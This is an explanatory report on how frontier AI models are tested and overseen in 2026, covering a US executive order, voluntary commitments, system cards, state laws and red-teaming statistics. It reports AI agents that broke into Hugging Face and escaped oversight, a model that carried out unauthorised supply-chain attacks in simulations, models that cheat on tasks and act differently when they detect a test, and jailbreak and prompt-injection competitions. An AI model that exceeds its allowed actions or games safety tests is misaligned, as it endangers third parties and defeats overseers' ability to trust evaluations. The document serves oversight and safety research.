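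President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting top AI executives. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and the final text cut this to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

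The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 sets up a voluntary process:

1. Officials develop a classified way to benchmark models' hacking abilities, and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials.
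2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The executive order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners. Some reports, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, instead describe the 30 days as coming before public release. If Alder 5 went to the government on 1 March, to trusted partners on 31 March and to the public on 21 April, officials would have had it for 51 days by the public launch.

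Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three would still comply with the order. The EU code's 20 business days is almost the same length, but companies face pressure under the code to allow enough time.

The order also leaves open what officials will do with a model once they have it. They could red team its safeguards, run the benchmark again or simply use it. The NSA breaks into foreign computer networks as well as protecting American ones, so it has reasons to want a model that is good at hacking. That is a reason to involve a civilian body such as CAISI, though it doesn't make the NSA's measurements wrong. The order mentions CAISI's parent, NIST, only as a channel for consultation.

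### When Washington asked companies to make Britain wait

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". AISI regained access after 17 days.

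The official's explanation fits the wording of the June order, since a foreign government's testers could count as "other trusted partners" and so have to wait. AISI therefore depends on the goodwill of the American government as well as the companies. If the two countries test one after the other, the second may have very little time before launch. Testing at the same time would avoid this, but each government might then have to trust the other with an unreleased model that can hack.

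### A finished framework that nobody else can read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary process. On 3 August a White House official said that they had finished on time, but gave no details of how they would measure models or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day the White House discussed the framework with leading companies. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

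Reporters have learned some of the framework's contents. It reportedly covers closed models (those with private weights) that are state of the art and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that it does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Officials from several agencies will share the review. During the review, the company must keep the model in a high-security environment, keep detailed access logs, and limit its own employees' use. Limiting employees' use could prevent some accidents, because the developer could not deploy the model internally while officials were still examining it.

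The administration has not explained why it is keeping the whole framework private, and Fortune (2026) found it unclear whether the motive was national security or a wish to avoid outside input. There are good reasons to keep parts of it secret. A developer that knew the benchmark's questions could train its model to do well, or to do badly if a high score meant more scrutiny. Foreign governments might also learn from the threshold which kinds of attack worry American officials most.

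Those reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework. The White House could publish who conducts a review, how long each stage takes and what happens when testers find a problem, just as an examination board keeps its questions secret but publishes the syllabus, pass mark and appeals procedure.

On 9 September, a coalition of 28 organisations asked the government to release the framework's standards, structure and operational details, while accepting that some portions might need to be withheld. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they argued that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes its own rules for frontier AI, and that showing it only to the largest companies could help those companies shape the market. The coalition includes Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which generally oppose regulation, as well as Public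 Citizen and the Center for American Progress, which generally favour it.

A columnist for Semafor was less worried about the secrecy. He agreed that it inspires little confidence, but suspected that "there isn't a ball to hide yet" because methods for testing these models are so immature. If he is right, the published document would contain little, but publishing it would still be useful because customers might otherwise assume that a government review was thorough.

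### What smaller developers stand to lose

Semafor pointed out beforehand that smaller companies not at the briefing would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. A start-up with one promising model might not know whether it qualifies, or whether its staff would have to stop using the model for a month.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports an exemption for developers of open-weight models. The exemption spares them a review and could help them catch up with the leading developers. But some fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government has apparently approved, and they are not sure whether they could volunteer for a review. A bank's security department, for example, might well insist on a reviewed model even if the review had covered only hacking.

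The exempt open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. If the current gap holds, a hacking ability that officials examine in a closed model in January could be available for anyone to download between May and August. An early review still gives defenders those months to fix their software, but an American company could release an open-weight model with the same ability without a government test.

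### Is it licensing by another name?

In Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the think tank argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. Its case rests mainly on what happened in the weeks after the order:

- On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public.
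- On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said that the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news".
- On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

The Center infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, but OpenAI's statements show only that it agreed to a request. Both sets of restrictions had eased by 9 July, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's Brad Smith* (2026). All three events took place before officials had finished the framework, so they are evidence of the government's power over developers rather than of how the framework works.

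The administration can cite section 3(c) of the order, under which nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On a close reading, the government's later actions do not contradict this clause, although the Center calls them a stark contradiction. The clause only prevents anyone from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence. It does not stop the Commerce Department from using export-control law, so it protects developers much less than it seems to.

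Comparing the arrangement with an ordinary licence makes the dispute easier to judge:

| Feature of an ordinary licence | What the order provides | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A company must apply before it sells | No such duty | OpenAI showed officials GPT-5.6 before launch |
| Officials can delay a sale | No such power | OpenAI limited its launch at their request |
| Officials can withdraw a product | No such power | The Commerce Department used export controls |
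| The criteria are public | The cyber benchmark is classified | The White House kept the framework private |
| A refused applicant can appeal | The order creates no enforceable rights | Any appeals procedure is unpublished |
| A licence holder may sell | No such assurance | OpenAI got a "green light" in one case |

Taking part is legally voluntary, since a company that ignores the framework breaks no rule in the order. But a leading American developer would take a serious risk by refusing, because officials have shown that they can take a product off the market by other means. In some ways the developer is worse off than a company applying for a licence, because it could give the government its model for 30 days, fix every problem that officials report and still face export controls on launch day.

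Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, also described the process to Nolan as de facto licensing. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, objected for the opposite reason. He told JURIST that the order still lets companies release powerful models without meaningful review and gives no clear guidance on how to handle the threats testers identify. Both objections can be correct, because an informal process can put heavy pressure on a company that officials distrust while letting another company release a risky model.

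### Should government testing be compulsory?

Microsoft joined the voluntary scheme in May 2026. By July its president, Brad Smith, was complaining to Fortune that "regulation without transparent or complete rules" made it hard for businesses to plan. In December Microsoft called for mandatory government testing before release at the "true frontier", meaning models that push the limits of what AI can do. That proposal goes well beyond the White House accord that other large developers signed in September, which relies on auditors the companies hire.

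Under Microsoft's proposal, companies would still test their own models and qualified outsiders would assess them, with closer scrutiny for greater risks. Governments would set standards for safety and robustness, and test results would inform decisions about which models may proceed and with what safeguards. Legislators would agree in advance on stronger measures for emergencies, up to limiting a developer's access to computing power. Governments would recognise one another's tests where the methods were equivalent, which might prevent another dispute like the one over AISI.

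Microsoft has a commercial interest in a rule for the most powerful models, because it would probably affect its rivals first. The Center for American Progress places OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly ahead of Microsoft in advanced models. But Microsoft's argument for legislation is sound, because informal pressure already gives officials much of the power of a licensing authority without the usual limits. The Center wants Congress to set those limits, including mandatory disclosure when the government restricts a model, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants to put a civilian agency in charge, one whose decisions outsiders can question.

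The practical difficulty is testing capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic released three models on 22 September alone. A team that tested them one at a time, for 30 days each, would need 90 days. A compulsory scheme would therefore need many more testers or a high threshold for which models it tests, or its reviews would become slow or superficial. A voluntary scheme can avoid this problem by letting some models through untested, but that does little to benefit the public.

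In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) proposes working with developers on good practice that could later inform formal standards, and does not ask for compulsory powers. This may be partly tactical, since AISI needs the companies' cooperation to do its job. It also warns that risks now emerge while developers are still building their models, too early for a test shortly before release to address. Microsoft proposes adding limits on AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves, and tightening those limits as the systems become more capable. Without such limits, even a compulsory test before release would miss internal models like the one behind most of the damage at Hugging Face.

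## Do developers keep the promise, and what if they do not?

Companies do most of their red teaming in private, so outsiders have to rely largely on what companies publish to judge whether they keep the promise. The available evidence is one detailed scoring study, the reports companies file under the G7 code, their system cards, and a few cases in which a test result visibly changed a release.

### Scores on the White House commitments

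Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (about 76%). The whole team resolved the disagreements.

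The average total score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The average for red teaming was only 35%, based on three indicators: whether the company's staff red teamed its models, whether outsiders did, and whether the testing covered all the risk areas in the commitment.

| Red-teaming points, out of 3 | Companies |
|---|---|
| 3 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 2 | Google, Meta, Nvidia |
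| 1 | Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 0 | Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce |

A company could score zero and still have kept its promise. Wang and colleagues point out that only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a company could have tested thoroughly without telling anyone. Adobe had said it red teamed its image generator, Firefly, but got no point because it was unclear which risks the testing covered. Microsoft got one point out of three, although its red team had carried out more than 80 operations by then. The study also scored each company's flagship model, but the July 2023 wording of the commitments did not cover flagships that trailed the industry's best.

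Some of the scores are debatable. Amazon got no point for external red teaming because the researchers found no evidence of it, but elsewhere in the study they note that Amazon had reported doing it. Giving Amazon that point would raise the average only from 35% to about 38%.

The results for public reporting are more damaging. The companies had promised to publish the results of adversarial testing for significant new models within scope, but the study found such results from only five of the 16: Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Amazon's technical report on its Nova models, for example, described the kinds of red teaming it used but left out the results. Because the companies had specifically promised to report results, a missing report for a model within scope is much closer to a broken promise than a missing description of the tests.

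Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 MIT Technology Review article in which journalists had reached similar conclusions. The journalists contacted the seven original signatories and got answers from six. They found that companies had taken steps on red teaming and watermarking, but found less evidence of progress on public reporting.

### Company reports under the G7 code

The G7 code has no signatories to score, but companies can report on how they follow it. The G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, to find ways to monitor the code's voluntary use, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). In February 2025 the OECD launched a set of standard questions based on the code's 11 actions.

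OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyses submissions from 20 organisations, while OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* later gives a first-round total of 25 reports. Participants included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as telecoms companies, advisory firms and educational institutions. Many said they used adversarial testing. OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* adds that more organisations were using AI tools to test other AI systems, and several used red teaming or "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together. Larger companies often focused on risks to society as a whole, such as bias or large-scale misuse, and smaller ones on risks in their own sector.

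The reports are better evidence that red teaming is common than that companies do it well. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a research group at a Mexican university, most reports described risk management in general terms and gave few figures. Some covered particular models, others a whole company's practices, and some organisations marked questions as "not applicable". These problems make it hard to compare developers, although allowing comparison was one of the main reasons for using standard questions.

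The OECD publishes the answers in full under each organisation's name, so a false answer could embarrass a company later. But it does not certify that the answers are true. CADE Project's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that a place on the OECD's list is not an endorsement. The next review will draw on reports received by 1 September 2026.

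### Three system cards from September 2026

System cards give more detail because each one covers particular models. Three from September 2026 are useful to compare: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also published an account of testing Astra, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

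| | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the card | 1 September | 3 September | 22 September |
| Outside testers | METR, on the ability to do AI research | AISI and Apollo Research, on alignment | Testers whom the summary does not name, on the ability to do AI research |
| Version tested | Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards, for the main risk tests | For AISI's simulations, a version without the filters that block cyberattacks | For tests of its behaviour as an agent, a version without the extra safeguards customers get |
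| Time outsiders had | Not given with the result | Not given with the result, but AISI tested before public release | Not given with the result |
| A notable finding | It could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon | It made unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of AISI's simulations | As an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than the other models tested |
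| Safeguards and release | General release of Fable with stricter filters, and Mythos for vetted users only | A limited group of organisations first, then paying customers within days | General release, with a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks |

The missing test lengths matter because an outside tester's agreement with the company is much better evidence after two months of testing than after two days. Anthropic reports that METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 were consistent with its own assessment, but does not say in its summary how long METR's work took. A company could include the length without revealing anything dangerous, and readers could then compare it with the 20 business days in the EU code.

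The results for Astra show why outside tests are worth having. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI cited this as evidence that Astra was its "most aligned model".

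AISI got the opposite ranking, finding that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It used language models to simulate whole hacking exercises, so nothing the tested models did could affect a real system. In 29.2% of the simulations, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install (Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). For example, it created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects.

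Both results can be right, because the scenarios differed. Astra may have learned to behave well in situations that resemble the Hugging Face incident without learning to respect limits in general. AISI had also switched off filters that would normally block some of these attacks, so its figure does not estimate what customers would experience. Still, a customer who saw only OpenAI's 0% would have had far too much confidence in the model. OpenAI did include a section on AISI's alignment tests in the system card, but AISI's separate account came out 25 days later.

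Outside testers who have little time may find it hard to publish before launch. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) two weeks later. The GPT-6.2 card has a public change log, where OpenAI could record outside results that arrive late.

### From a finding to a release

Safety frameworks usually connect test results to release decisions through "if-then" commitments, which require a company to take certain steps if a model reaches a certain level of ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies commonly measure what a model can do without safeguards, then add safeguards and assess the remaining risk, often with help from red teaming.

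In one documented case of delay, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 9 June, announced the launch of Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. Fable 5 had filters that passed questions on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and at first went only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

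So the finding about hacking delayed general access to this class of model by about two months and led to a permanent split into two versions. Anthropic still used this arrangement in November, when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The safeguards kept changing after the June launch. In August, Anthropic adjusted Fable 5's filters to block about 85% fewer biology requests, because they were stopping too many harmless ones (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The filters continued to block work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The change could help biologists with no loss of safety, but it is large enough to need a new round of red teaming, since any done before the launch tested filters that customers no longer use.

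In the Mythos case, the company itself decided to delay the launch. It is often unclear who inside a company could insist on a delay when others want to launch. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies gave their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority to deal with risks, and found it only for Google and Inflection. Outside testers such as METR and AISI can warn a company but cannot stop it. The US government can, as it showed in June when export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos.

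### Does a published threshold bind the company?

Crossing a threshold usually affects how a company releases a model, not whether it does. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached its CB-1 threshold, meaning the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It still released the model, with strong biology safeguards on the public version. The Seoul commitments allow this if safeguards reduce the risk enough.

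The company also judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the next threshold, CB-2, for models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the month before, lists updated thresholds for both new weapons and automated AI research. The update is not evidence that Anthropic moved the threshold to suit the model, because updates can also make a threshold stricter or clearer. But Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it and judged its own model against it, and the voluntary codes don't require anyone else to agree.

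For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks that could be found and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. Of the changes traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. Changing "must" to "may" in a commitment to commission outside testing, for example, would count as weakening it.

Companies often failed to make these changes clear. Zhu compared each change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a blog post or a list of changes. On the strict measure, 64% of significant changes were "silent", meaning that the account left out what had changed, the direction of the change, or both. A looser measure counted a change as silent only if the account left out that type of commitment entirely, and the figure was 30%. On the strict measure, 70% of changes that weakened a commitment were silent, compared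 with 52% of those that strengthened one.

Companies varied widely in how they disclosed changes to their policies. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of each revision of its main policy since version 2.2. These copies show every edit, but readers still have to work out which edits matter. xAI published no account of the changes in any of its four revisions.

These figures warrant caution for two reasons. An AI model from the Claude family did the first round of coding, and no one besides Zhu independently coded the changes, although repeated runs by the model gave similar results. A weaker commitment can also be sensible, for example if a company drops a test that no longer measures anything useful. Neither point explains why companies would announce improvements more clearly than cuts. A company can therefore keep to its current framework after quietly weakening the commitments it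 had a year earlier.

### Reputation and customers

A company's reputation can suffer when it breaks a promise, but only if people find out. Anthropic has made its promises easier to check with a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each. Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same, though they note that the page does not prove Anthropic has met its commitments.

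Peer pressure may help. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored 74% on average across all the White House commitments, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. But the members also have the most at stake in frontier AI, and most are very large, so they might have published more even without the forum.

Customers' influence is mixed. All 16 signatories reported what their models could do, but only five published the results of adversarial testing, which suggests customers have pressed harder on ability than on safety. Customers may even push companies to weaken safeguards. A biologist whose harmless questions keep getting blocked will complain or switch to a competitor, while people who might suffer from a misused model usually have no contract with the developer.

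A large customer could make red teaming enforceable by writing it into its contract with a developer. A bank, for example, might require the developer to have outsiders test each new version for 20 days and to share the results. If the developer skipped the test, the bank could sue or refuse to pay, which it could not easily do over a general promise to the White House.

### What the Federal Trade Commission has done

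The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, even about promises the law did not require them to make. Suppose a developer advertises that outside experts red team every model before launch, then launches one that no outsider has tested. The FTC could argue that the advertisement was deceptive. If the developer had said only that it took safety seriously, the FTC would have much less to disprove, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

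The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reported the investigation on 30 September, amid scrutiny of security incidents the companies had not previously disclosed. Two weeks later, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

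A person familiar with the investigation told Axios that each demand was more than 50 pages long and that the FTC planned to make senior AI executives testify about their products. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) recounts that the FTC asked for marketing materials as well as documents about security incidents and safeguards. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency may compare what the companies told customers with what they did. The agency uses document demands and testimony to gather evidence before deciding whether to bring a case, so they don't show that either company deceived anyone.

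### California's law on safety frameworks

California has gone further than the federal government by giving companies' safety promises legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer's framework says that outside experts will red team every major model, the developer is legally required to make that happen.

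*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while letting the government check what they say. According to the report, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be. This decision will largely determine how much the law can do for red teaming, because a company can easily keep a promise to do only "appropriate" testing.

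Companies must also justify material changes to a framework within 30 days. Zhu thinks this is the wrong requirement, because a company can explain why it revised a document without listing everything it changed. Requiring companies to list each change would add little work and make it much harder for them to weaken a promise unnoticed.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, state officials said the break-in did not meet the law's threshold for reporting an incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, said that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.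 But the reporting threshold is separate from the duty to follow a framework, so an incident too small to report could still show that a developer broke its promise.

New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, which also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

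California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has used older laws to pursue OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. His department subpoenaed the company at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued it in mid-November.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The state, which still has to prove these allegations, is asking for civil penalties and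 a court order.

The White House commitment of July 2023 did not cover OpenAI's unreleased internal model, but the state's argument applies whether or not a model is released. If the argument succeeds, companies could be liable for misleading the public about how safely they run their tests. They might respond by supervising tests more closely or by saying less about them.

Three days after the department announced the lawsuit, the state published proposals for stronger rules. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set minimum safety standards, and independent testers would check companies during training, development and deployment. Officials could also order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Newsom had already signed two laws that prepare for outside checks.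 SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The proposals are only recommendations, so for now developers in California still write their own safety frameworks, though they must follow the ones they publish.

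## Does red teaming make AI systems safer?

A developer could keep every promise to red team its models and still sell dangerous ones. Red teaming makes people safer only if testers find real flaws, developers fix them, and the fixes reduce harm once a system is in use. There is strong evidence that red teams find flaws, but the evidence on fixes is mixed, and there is hardly any on whether red teaming reduces harm once systems are in use.

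### Red teams nearly always find something

Feffer and colleagues studied six early red-teaming exercises on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2. All six revealed harmful or risky behaviour, and each red team seemed to catch problems that more systematic tests had missed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has had similar results with newer models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that testers have found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request, in every system whose safeguards they have attacked. The jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. The report was published on 18 December 2025 and covers two years, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

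Members of the public find flaws too. Two large competitions invited people to attack AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails or editing code. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier competition, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the later.

| | Results published July 2025 | Results published March 2026 |
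|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes as a share of attempts | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |

The tasks were different, so the similar success rates don't mean that security failed to improve. In most scenarios of the later competition, participants had to make an agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to its user. The event lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 scored scenarios, and against Claude in 13.

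These rates do not show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to provoke, while a real attacker would usually have to guess. But participants could not adapt their attack within a conversation after the agent replied.

### What a clean result proves

If a red team makes 300 independent attempts to get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, and all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%.

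If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 failed attempts and no successes, the limit is 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The 1% is an upper limit at 95% confidence, so the true rate may be much lower or zero. If the true rate were above 1%, a team would fail 300 times in a row less than 5% of the time.

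Attackers often make many more attempts than testers, so they can find what the testers missed:

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that 300 test attempts all fail | Chance that 1,000 attackers' attempts succeed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 10% |

At a true rate of 0.1%, the red team would probably report no successful attacks, and the attackers would probably succeed. The 0.5% row matches the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 in the later competition, where participants beat the model about 60 times in 12,000 attempts. A red team making 300 independent attempts at that rate would have a 22% chance of finding nothing.

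Whether 300 attempts are enough depends on how much harm a single success could do. A company testing for rude replies can probably accept a rate of 1%. For instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people, one success may be too many, and 300 failed attempts are weak reassurance.

### Why real attempts are not independent

The rule of three assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one does not affect the next. But real attackers learn from their failures. They can read a refusal, change the request and try again.

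Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* tests 15 models against single-request attacks and longer attacks over several turns of conversation. The single-request attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 2.74% of the time, and the longer attacks 24.68% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 2.19% and 11.16%. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about these numbers, but it also reports that three Amazon models resisted the longer attacks better than the single-request ones.

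Extra attempts could explain part of the increase for GPT-5.4, since ten independent requests, each with a 2.74% chance of success, would produce at least one success about 24% of the time. They cannot explain the Amazon results, because extra independent attempts cannot lower the chance of success. Earlier turns in a conversation seem to change how a model responds to later ones, which can help or hinder the attacker.

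Attempts most clearly stop being independent after one succeeds, because the attacker can reuse the attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker would need about 200 attempts on average to beat Claude Opus 4.5 once, but repeating the success might take only two more. If she posted the attack online, other people could use it without making the first 200 attempts.

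An attack that works on one company's model can also work on others. The organisers reran 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. A red team that breaks a well-defended model has therefore probably found an attack that other developers need to know about.

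The total number of successes in the competition rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, but this does not show that attempts were independent. The organisers removed exact repeats of an attack on the same model and scenario, so the simplest kind of reuse could not affect the totals. Successes against several models also came faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an approach that worked and were repeating it.

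Red teams can have the opposite problem of making attempts that are too similar. Suppose the 300 nerve-agent attempts consist of 30 ideas, each tried ten times. If the chatbot responds to an idea much the same way each time, the team has in effect made only about 30 independent attempts. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 10% instead of 1%, and even that assumes the team's ideas are as good as an attacker's.

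Red teaming may not make AI systems safer. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) reports tests of customer-service agents that had to follow an airline's or a retailer's policies. Standard attacks were much less effective than attacks designed around those policies. A company that tried only standard attacks would have overestimated its agent's safety.

One skilled person can also make a large difference. In the later competition, one participant produced a family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A red team without that person might have made thousands of attempts and still missed the weakness.

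When red teamers find no flaw in one version of a system, the next version may still have one. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype set of filters, and 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours without finding one. In February 2025 the company let the public attack a newer version for about a week. Of the 339 people who took part, four passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two results are not directly comparable, because the prototype refused far more harmless questions, but a customer who had relied on the first result would have been too confident about the newer version.

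### When a model notices the test

A test that finds no problems is also less reassuring if the model behaves differently for testers than for customers. Many models now recognise when they are being tested. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

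Some models may behave better when they notice that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes giving Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the instructions began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same statement reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The findings come from a few days' work on one task, and peralice describes them as very tentative.

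OpenAI found a difference in the other direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to things like warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions changed the results in opposite directions.

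The two findings may be compatible. The sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour mentioned both a test and its purpose, which was to measure behaviour, so the model may have responded to the hint about the purpose. If so, testers should worry more about what a model thinks they want to see than about whether it suspects a test.

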